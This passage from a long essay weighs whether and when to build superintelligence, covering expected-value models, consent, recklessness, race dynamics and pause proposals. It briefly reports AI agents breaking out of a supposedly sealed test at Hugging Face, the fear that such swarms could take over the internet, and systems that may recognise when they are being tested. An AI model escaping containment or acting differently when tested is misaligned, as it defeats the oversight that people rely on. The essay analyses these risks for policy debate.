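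Bostrom considers such advances more likely if superintelligence is decades away, but he does not estimate their probability. This is a serious gap in an argument that relies on the daily death toll, because some of the progress could come from AI itself. He mentions specialised systems, and uses of a very capable system that would not require full deployment. A confined system would be slower than one with more freedom to act and would still carry some risk, but it could deliver part of the medical benefit during the pause and so reduce the number of deaths that result from waiting.

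## What if future generations count, or no probability can be trusted?

On the impersonal view, which Bostrom's 2026 model leaves out, the lives of possible future people count in full, so extinction is much worse than eight billion deaths. That strengthens the case for waiting, unless something else might destroy humanity in the meantime.

### Counting people who might live

Bostrom has estimated, on fairly conservative assumptions, that 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could yet live on Earth. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, uses this figure to show how future generations change the sum. Suppose humanity puts off superintelligence for a year, and 62 million people die whom a successful launch would have saved. If the delay lowers the chance of extinction by x, it saves an average of 10¹⁶ · x future lives. It is therefore worthwhile when

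10¹⁶ · x > 62,000,000, which means x > 0.0000000062.

When future generations count, cutting the risk by about 6 in a billion is enough to justify the delay. If only present people count, the same delay needs a cut of 0.8 percentage points, over a million times larger. Even a century's delay would need a cut of less than one in a million once future generations are included.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by a different route. He calculated that if people could settle the galaxies around our own, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a year's delay would lose less than a billionth of all possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that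 a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should put safety before speed, but one who counts only existing people has to balance the two. In a note to the online version of his 2026 paper, Bostrom says he had planned to cover the impersonal case too, but left it for later work that "might never get done".

If 10¹⁶ future people count, even a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh almost anything else. Häggström points out that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, but 10 billion if those future people are included. On Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlement and digital minds, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ can correspond to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, so nobody could follow such calculations in daily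 life. Economists can get similar results without assuming space settlement. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a social planner who cares enough about the future would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove a risk of extinction that looks almost negligible.

This objection is a good reason not to halt AI just to cut the risk by 6 in a billion. Nobody could measure so small a change, and for all anyone knows a pause might raise the risk by that much. But the objection has little force if waiting would cut the risk by a percentage point. Even someone who ignores every probability below one in a thousand would have to count a cut that large, and whether to wait would still depend on how much future lives count.

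Possible people may also have no claim on us at all. Bostrom explains why someone with a person-affecting view would think so. Any choice with large effects on the future changes which sperm meets which egg, and so who is born. The people born as a result are not worse off because of the choice, since they would not have existed without it. But this reasoning would also allow us to leave a poisoned planet to the people of 2200.

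A middle option between the two views is to give possible people some fraction of the weight of present ones. At a thousandth of the weight, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts extinction risk by at least about 6 in a million. At a millionth, the required cut is about 0.34 percentage points, still less than half of what it is when future people count for nothing. Future people therefore affect the answer unless we give them almost no weight.

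The figure of 10¹⁶ may be far too high. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that Bostrom and others have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk. One reason, given in *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, is that humanity probably does not have a very long future to lose if every future century is dangerous too. Suppose each coming century carries a 20% risk of extinction and 10 billion people live in each. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries and 40 billion more people, and a year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.13 percentage points to be worthwhile. According to the summary, preventing extinction becomes overwhelmingly valuable again if people can eliminate most of the later risks and the world improves quickly. Enthusiasts for superintelligence usually believe that it could do both, so they have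 more reason than most people to fear a failed launch.

### When not building is also dangerous

So far the impersonal sum has left out anything else that could wipe out humanity during the wait. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers carry a combined extinction risk of 0.1% a year, and there would otherwise be 10¹⁶ future people, each year of waiting would lose an average of ten trillion lives. That is over 100,000 times the 62 million ordinary deaths. Anyone who takes the impersonal view is therefore mainly comparing one extinction risk with another.

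Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this comparison. It has a background risk, which builds up for as long as people wait, and a one-off risk from launching the superintelligence. Write h for the yearly background hazard and p(t) for the chance that a launch after t years succeeds. The model assumes that success ends the background danger and that failure kills everyone. Humanity survives the wait with probability e^(−ht), so the overall chance of a good outcome is

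e^(−ht) · p(t).

Waiting raises p(t) but lowers the other factor. The best moment to launch comes when the two effects cancel out:

p′(t) / p(t) = h.

The left side is the proportional rate of safety improvement, meaning how fast the chance of success is growing relative to its present size. People should wait as long as this rate exceeds the background hazard.

In one example, the background hazard is 0.1% a year, and the AI risk starts at 20% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year.

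| Years of waiting | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

In Binder's model, the best wait is about 30 years. After that, each extra year adds more danger than its safety work removes. If h is the rate at which humanity might die out during the wait and r is the rate at which the AI risk falls, the AI risk at the best launch time is h / (h + r), here about 1%. In Bostrom's person-affecting model, with nearly the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is when the AI risk is 19%. His formula has almost the same form, but in place of h it uses the rate at which individuals die, which is much higher.

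The result depends heavily on the hazard. At 1% a year, people should launch once the AI risk is down to 9%, and a government that feared its own destruction might well put the hazard that high. If safety work achieved nothing, then under the rule people should launch at once at any risk short of certain death, because a constant hazard kills everyone eventually. But the hazard could change. Treaties that halved it from the start would lengthen the best wait in the example by about seven years. Developing AI could raise it. In an interview with Daniel Filan, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worried that American limits on chip sales to China, imposed partly out of concern about AI, might make China more aggressive towards Taiwan.

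Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?*, written in 2023 while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would accept from AI development, and gives Aaronson's reason as the hope that AI will save humanity from other threats. Aaronson discusses that hope separately from the Faust parameter. He writes that he does not know whether AI can help with climate change, war and other threats, but wants to see what happens when people try.

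The hope of averting other dangers can sometimes justify launching AI at a 2% risk. If AI would end a background hazard of 0.1% a year, launching at 2% is safer than living with that hazard for more than about 20 years. Launching may then be better than never launching, but waiting could be better still. If another year of safety work would cut the AI risk by a tenth, or 0.2 percentage points, it would be safer to wait that year, because the background hazard would add only 0.1 points.

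Häggström adds that nobody should apply such a limit to each new model separately. At a 2% risk per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. This assumes the risks are independent, which they may not be. If alignment turns out to be easy, for instance, all 35 might be safe. But a limit on what humanity will accept has to cover the whole programme, and a 2% limit spread over 35 independent releases allows less than 0.06% for each. Häggström declines to name his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

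### Choosing without probabilities

All of these calculations require probabilities that people may be unable to defend. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks what regulators should do in that case. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that there is a problem because we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and mysterious noises. That doesn't mean the dogs know the odds, or that anyone should rely on such numbers.

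Sunstein considers it arbitrary to treat every possibility as equally likely when probabilities are unknown. A person who lists two outcomes of building superintelligence, survival and extinction, gets a 50% risk of extinction. If they then split survival into living freely and living under AI control, the risk falls to a third, although they have learnt nothing new.

The maximin rule needs no probabilities. People who follow it choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, B looks sensible.

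Maximin doesn't favour either building superintelligence now or waiting, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. A superintelligence could kill everyone, but if we wait, a pandemic or a nuclear war could do so before a superintelligence can prevent it. Anyone who rejects every option that could end in extinction must therefore reject both. You might break the tie by calling the danger from AI more realistic, and Gardiner does require a threat to be credible. But as Sunstein notes, dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is already a claim about its probability.

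John Rawls, the best-known defender of maximin, thought it suited only situations in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, the rejected options could end in something unacceptable, and the chooser cares very little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees. The decision to build superintelligence arguably meets the first two conditions. The third depends on whose interests count. A cancer patient whom superintelligence might cure cares a great deal about the gains. On the impersonal view, a delay of several years loses almost nothing if the gains still come afterwards. But waiting doesn't guarantee a safe minimum if something else could destroy humanity first.

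In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) recommends special precautions against the worst case whenever an outcome could be catastrophic. He does so partly because of uncertainty, but also because people sometimes underrate catastrophic losses and politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. In his 2024 essay, Sunstein makes the choice depend on how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and on what people would lose by preventing it. People can often estimate both roughly without any probabilities. If a new technology could bring gains of $2 billion a year or losses of $10 million, maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein would probably allow the technology because society can easily absorb the loss.

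No one could recover from extinction, so the case for some precaution against building now is strong. Under a permanent ban, people would give up extraordinary gains in health and wealth, and perhaps protection against other catastrophes. They would give up much less by pausing for a few years, or by launching a system with very little latitude. Sunstein's approach therefore supports these measures better than it supports a permanent ban, but it doesn't determine how long a pause should last.

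His approach also needs some test of which dangers to take seriously, because a society that spent heavily on every imaginable catastrophe would have nothing left for known, ordinary dangers. The danger from AI passes a reasonable test because present systems already misbehave. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) finds a much weaker precautionary principle sensible, which is that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is no reason to refuse to regulate. This principle answers a developer who says that nobody has proved the danger, but it does not help a government choose between a safety test and a ban.

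### Using a range of probabilities

Total ignorance is rare, and people who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and suggests a break-even test. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it without waiting for a better estimate.

The same test works for a year's delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI risk is now between 5% and 50%, and that a year of safety work would remove between 5% and 20% of that risk. The delay would then cut the risk by between 0.25 and 10 percentage points.

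| What counts as the cost of a year's delay | Cut needed to justify it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths among people alive today | 0.8 points | Depends on where the truth lies |
| A background extinction hazard of 0.1% | At most 0.1 points | Wait, wherever the truth lies |
| A background extinction hazard of 1% | Up to about 1 point | Depends on where the truth lies |

In the second case, people can agree to wait even if their estimates of the risk differ tenfold. But if safety work might achieve nothing, the lower end of the range is zero and none of the three cases clearly favours waiting. Someone who took every published estimate of the risk seriously would also have almost no information. The test still helps to identify which disagreement matters, which here is about how much a year of safety work would achieve.

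### Waiting before an irreversible step

A developer who delays launching a superintelligence can still launch it later, but may never be able to recall it after launch. Economists treat the freedom to decide later as an option with its own value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, restates a standard result: a firm should generally require more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment with uncertain returns. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein applies the idea to regulation. He thinks that when regulators don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later.

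A small example shows where the value comes from. Let a successful superintelligence be worth 1, life without it 0.6 and extinction 0. The system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case launching it kills everyone. Waiting a year subtracts 0.01, for the people who die in the meantime. During that year, researchers run a test that is equally accurate for safe and dangerous systems, and the developer launches the system only if it passes.

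| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 0.60 |
| Launch now | 0.80 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then launch | 0.79 |
| Wait for a test that is right 75% of the time | 0.80 |
| Wait for a test that is right 90% of the time | 0.87 |

Waiting for the better test is better than launching now or never launching. A simple comparison of costs and benefits would show only that launching now is better than never launching. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the test is right at least three times in four. The calculation also assumes that researchers know how accurate the test is, which is hard to establish when the system may recognise that it is being tested.

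Some models assume that waiting improves safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies option theory to the race for advanced AI, uses a learning rate that is always above zero, so safety increases with the time before deployment. That may be realistic while researchers are making progress, but the case for waiting depends on whether this assumption holds. A pause in which nobody did safety research would teach people very little, and the deaths and background risks would continue.

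Besides committing or waiting, firms can often run a pilot project. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a firm can do this at limited cost, learn from it, and still decide against full adoption. Aaronson makes a similar case for AI in his interview with Filan. He argues that science advances only with a clear mathematical theory or with data, and that for decades AI alignment had neither. He compares the problem to an old shower that runs freezing cold, where you have to turn the tap far enough to feel some warmth, but the water may scald you if you turn it too fast.

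So "waiting to learn" sometimes has to involve building something, such as systems that are capable enough to be informative but not capable enough to do irreversible harm. A pilot keeps the option open only if the developer can end it. The Hugging Face break-in began in a supposedly sealed test, and a superintelligence that escaped from such a test might leave people with no further choice.

People also have to choose when to do the learning. Bostrom's plan of pausing only once the capability exists leaves much of it until late. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early period of safety research with a later one of the same length. Early knowledge protects people through more of the development that follows, but may lose value as systems change. The early period is better if research is equally productive at every stage and its lessons carry over fully to later systems.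 Postponing the research is better only if stronger models make it more productive and early knowledge would have lost value. Even then, the later pause may be too dangerous because the more capable system already exists. The comparison leaves out, among other things, the possibility that safety research speeds up the development of more capable systems, which would weaken the case for starting early.

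## May developers impose the risk on everyone, and does a race excuse them?

Showing that a gamble is good for the people exposed to it does not show that somebody else may take it for them. Häggström illustrates this with a taxi ride in which you are in the back seat with the two people you are closest to, and the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would say no.

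Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether OpenAI should release its model GPT-5. He sees three differences and thinks they all call for more restraint from Altman. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, a disaster could kill eight billion people rather than four people, and the driver at least asks the passengers.

The comparison of stakes is the weakest of these points, because the possible benefits of AI are larger too. If each passenger has about 40 years left, a 1% risk of death shortens their life by 146 days on average, about 42,000 times the time they would save. That is reason enough to refuse, without any theory of consent. A taxi full of seriously ill people on their way to hospital, who might die if they wait for the bridge, is closer to Bostrom's view. Jumping could then be a good bet, but the driver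 should still ask the passengers, because the lives are theirs. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient by assuming the patient would agree, but developers can ask the people they would put at risk.

### A risk that nobody can decline

Informed consent works in medicine because patients who refuse an operation stop only their own, but nobody can opt out of a risk of extinction. Häggström describes a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Giving every person a veto would make almost every large project impossible. If one person in a million objected to superintelligence, there would be 8,000 vetoes. Anything less than a veto exposes some people to the risk against their will, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

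Giving everyone a veto would not be neutral either, because someone with a terminal illness who hopes for a cure has not agreed to the delay. Endangering people is still different from failing to rescue them, and most of us think it needs more justification. But neither a project nor a ban could get everyone's consent, so requiring it does little to help us choose between them.

Häggström's own answer is collective consent. In 2025 he called for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his reply to Bostrom, whose paper does not discuss consent, he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No institution could hold such a vote today, and an election in the United States, where the leading companies are, would reach only about 4% of humanity. A majority vote also gives weaker permission here than usual, because people who lose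 an ordinary election can try to reverse the result at the next one, but no one could reverse an extinction. That might be a reason to require much more than a bare majority.

Hansson proposes a different test, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for instance, but nearly everybody gains from a world with cars. Building superintelligence would currently fail this test, because a few companies create the risk and nothing guarantees everyone else a share of the gains. Governments could try to guarantee a share, for example by promising free access to new therapies, but the promise would help people only if the launch succeeded and governments could still enforce it afterwards.

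Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the action. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. This approach does not automatically favour caution, although it sounds like a protection for people unwilling to take the risk. Take again the seriously ill patient whose chance of survival a year's wait would lower by 10 percentage points, even if it removed a 10% risk from AI. A healthy 20-year-old would lose almost exactly as much by not waiting. If the wait removed only half the risk, the patient would have a much stronger complaint than the 20-year-old.

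Contractualism is more helpful when there are other options. If doctors could treat the patient with drugs designed by a confined system, the patient would have little reason to reject a delay, while the 20-year-old would still have a strong reason to reject the launch. So a developer that wants to justify the risk to each person would have to show that it had looked for safer ways to deliver the same benefits.

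### When is taking a risk reckless?

Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk and their conduct departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in their position.

Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, whereas negligence means failing to notice a danger that one should have noticed. The heads of the leading companies could hardly claim to have been unaware. Häggström recalls that in 2023 Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public letter on the risk of extinction. Nobody can defend a precise probability, but that would not help them. A man who fires a gun into a house without knowing whether anyone is home is aware of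 the danger, even if he could not give the odds.

Under the Code, people cause a result "knowingly" only if they are practically certain that it will follow, which is a stricter standard than recklessness. A developer that launched a system it believed had a 10% chance of killing everyone would not be killing knowingly, but it could well be reckless. In everyday speech, "knowingly taking a risk" means only being aware of the risk, which recklessness already requires.

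The law sets no fixed percentage at which a risk becomes "substantial" and "unjustifiable". A 1% risk of death is outrageous if the aim is to save five minutes, but a surgeon may run a 20% risk if the patient would otherwise die and has agreed to the operation. A developer could similarly argue that the benefits justify the risk, and point to how much it spends on safety. That spending counts if it reduces the danger, but the developer must still justify any substantial risk that it knows remains. The surgeon can also rely on the patient's consent and the absence of a safer treatment. Developers have so far not established that the people at risk consent or that there is no safer alternative.

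Even if the charge fits, the law may be a poor deterrent. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Amodei, agrees. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to prevent a small accident, but no one would be alive to sue a company that caused human extinction.

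### What the public has said

Häggström thinks polls show that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites 2023 press reports about Americans who did not want AI smarter than humans, and February 2025 reports about Britons who wanted stricter rules than their government did.

The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. They want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

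Both conditions must be met, so the public could refuse a system that scientists agreed was safe, and public enthusiasm would not permit a launch that scientists thought dangerous. The scientific condition is clearly not met today, since about half of the AI researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. But the statement does not define a consensus, or specify which public must agree and how much of it. A handful of dissenting scientists could block the technology for ever under a strict reading, which comes close to Hansson's veto, while a loose reading would let the developers' own experts announce that a consensus existed.

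Tens of thousands of people signed, but they were self-selected, so their number does not show what most people think. A poll with a representative sample is better evidence, although an answer to a pollster is not informed consent. The same person might support a ban "until AI is proven safe" but oppose "delaying a cure for cancer". Bostrom adds that stated preferences can differ from people's interests, because people may misjudge the risks and benefits or give the answer that sounds respectable.

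These doubts weaken a claim of consent more than a claim of refusal. A surgeon needs a patient's informed consent to operate, but a refusal counts even if it is badly informed. So if the public were badly informed, developers would lack its permission whether it supported or opposed them.

Consent might be possible even though developers don't know what a superintelligence would do. Volunteers in early drug trials agree to take substances whose effects nobody fully knows, provided doctors tell them this. The public could likewise accept a system with unknown goals if its makers said plainly that the goals were unknown and that everyone's life was at stake. They would have to tell people well beyond the West, since India and China alone have over a third of the world's people.

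### The argument that someone else will build it

Company leaders often say they are going ahead despite their fears because, if they stopped, others would build the same thing, perhaps with less care. According to Häggström, Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), companies are now also under pressure to continue because roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and because policymakers fear that China will take the lead if American companies slow down alone.

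In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose a company that races gains 15 units of profit and influence, while the added danger harms each person on Earth, including its own staff, by 10 units.

| | Company B holds back | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0, everyone else: 0 | A: −10, B: +5, everyone else: −10 |
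| **Company A races** | A: +5, B: −10, everyone else: −10 | A: −5, B: −5, everyone else: −20 |

Developer A is 5 units better off if it races, whatever developer B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and both lose, although each would have ended up with 0 if neither had raced. Everyone else loses the most and has no part in the decision.

The game changes if the danger comes entirely from the first superintelligence, so that a second competitor adds none. Suppose everyone loses 20 units when the first one is built. No company then gains by starting the race, because it would win 15 and lose 20. But once a rival has started, the danger exists anyway and joining brings in 15. Each company would gladly hold back if it were sure the other would, so companies mainly need proof that their rivals have stopped, rather than the penalty for racing that they need in the first game.

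Anthropic's description of its own position fits the second game. In June 2026 its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the head of its research institute, proposed coordination that would let leading companies verify that rivals around the world had stopped or slowed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they wanted to prevent anyone from using a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret.

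A dilemma explains why companies race, but it does not by itself excuse them. Häggström compares a company that always gives in to the incentives to race with a player who defects in every round. A better defence appeals to marginal risk, the risk a developer adds compared with holding back. Suppose a rival is certain to build a superintelligence with a 20% risk of catastrophe. A more careful developer could build one with a 10% risk and would have an even chance of finishing first. If only the first system built affects the risk, joining the race lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. The table shows what happens when these assumptions change.

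| Assumptions | Risk if the developer holds back | Risk if it joins | Effect of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| The rival copies some safeguards, cutting its own risk to 14% | 20% | 12% | −8 points |
| The developer is no safer than its rival | 20% | 20% | None |
| Without competition, the rival would go ahead only 70% of the time | 14% | 15% | +1 point |
| A closer race raises both risks by half, to 15% and 30% | 20% | 22.5% | +2.5 points |
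| The last two together | 14% | 22.5% | +8.5 points |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the defence needs several facts to be true at once.

The claim that rivals would go ahead is partly right. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, researchers at MIRI, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause by a single American company would probably achieve less, since its American rivals are close behind. But companies also respond to one another. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Giving evaluators access is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing,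 so this is only modest evidence that restraint would spread. Häggström also doubts that China's leaders want to destroy the world any more than America's leaders do.

Every developer has a reason to believe that it is the careful one, but they cannot all be right. Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has had incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe. Competition also favours the developer that most underestimates the danger. Suppose five developers each have an unsafe system and would stop if they recognised the danger, but each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A developer that is more confident of its system's safety than its peers are of theirs should therefore suspect that it is mistaken.

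The historical record counts most strongly against joining the race because it suggests that joining speeds the race up. Häggström recounts how DeepMind set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, how distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company founded in the name of safety became another competitor in the race.

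Amodei replies that Anthropic can start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This effect, shown in the second row of the table, is probably real. He concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into both a safety race and a capabilities race. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even the best current safety practices are woefully inadequate. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and Amodei offers examples but no measurement.

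Even if a developer lowers the total risk by joining the race, it still has not obtained anyone's permission. A taxi driver who joins a street race because the other drivers are worse may make a crash less likely, but the passengers have not agreed to be in a race. A developer that justifies building superintelligence on the grounds that others would build it anyway must also be willing to stop if they stop, and should be working to bring that about.

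### Proposals to slow down or stop

Many people inside the companies now say they want such coordination. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter, has 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. It says that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

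The letter does not call for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that they did not want one now but wanted to be able to slow down later. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters if each company would stop once it knew the others would. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment.

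In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew much wider public attention to the subject, Amodei himself called for slower progress. He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

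Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying the dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But in his November essay he still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

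Amodei's main proposal for a speed limit is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it lasted. These figures are medians from an uncertain model, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it would apply to every small improvement. Even so, the estimated delay from the longer wait is well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

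Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks American companies should resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that governments could limit the risk itself and have independent assessors enforce the limit. Its example is a cap of 1% existential risk per month. If a company ran that risk every month, the total would reach 11% in a year and 45% in five years. The figure is harmless as an illustration, but adopting it as policy would permit far more danger than the public has ever agreed to.

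The MIRI researchers make the most far-reaching proposal, a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit several existing models exceed, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms. The researchers admit that the plan would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry, giving up America's lead and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it.

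In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced one in the US Congress. No government has enacted a ban. Opponents point out that no precise threshold separates a very advanced AI system from a superintelligence, which makes a ban hard to write and enforce.

### How a pause could backfire

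Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. One is bad timing. If a pause comes before researchers can use it well, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. They may also ignore the next warning if campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't happen. Amodei answers that present models have made the extra time worth having. The MIRI researchers expect a halt to become harder to verify as hardware spreads and AI research speeds up, so waiting for the perfect moment is also risky.

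A pause could also drive the work elsewhere. Developers might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and if the rules exempted national security, the work might move into military programmes with less public oversight. Governments that had signed an agreement might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating. The natural response is verification, since training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But verification gets harder as better algorithms allow a smaller hidden cluster to achieve more, so the draft agreement restricts research as well as chips.

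The same restrictions address Bostrom's worry about an overhang. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during a pause on training, developers could make a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ended. A pause that covers only large training runs carries this risk, and the leap could be larger after a longer pause.

But stricter controls add to Bostrom's concerns about power. A system strong enough to police the world's computing could push governments in a totalitarian direction. A temporary halt could also become permanent by habit. The people who control such decisions are rarely very old or very sick, so when the halt is due to end they may prefer to wait a little longer, and their successors may feel the same. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single body controlled the timing, and a strict global treaty would create such a body.

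This is the most serious item on the list, because permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. The MIRI researchers reply that their plan carries less authoritarian risk than the present course, which might let a few companies or governments control overwhelmingly powerful AI. An expiry date would also help, since governments would have to renew the halt openly, but the halt could then lapse while the systems were still dangerous. The Statement on Superintelligence has the opposite weakness, because it sets conditions for lifting the ban but no date by which anyone must review it.

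Bostrom's political worries are easier to check against events. He feared that pressure for a pause might make companies unite to play down the risk. After Amodei's September essay, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind instead expressed support for his proposal. Bostrom also feared that talk of a pause would intensify rivalry between states, and the early reactions fit that fear more closely. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Yet the White House also took steps that month towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

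The other items on Bostrom's list, such as recession, violent extremism and regulation that produces paperwork instead of safety, are also possible. A longer pause would also leave people exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might reduce. Bostrom calls the ways to backfire "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities. A list cannot show that a pause is worse than no pause, any more than a list of ways AI could kill everyone shows that it will. He also mentions that campaigning could have benefits even if it fails, such as more money for safety research.

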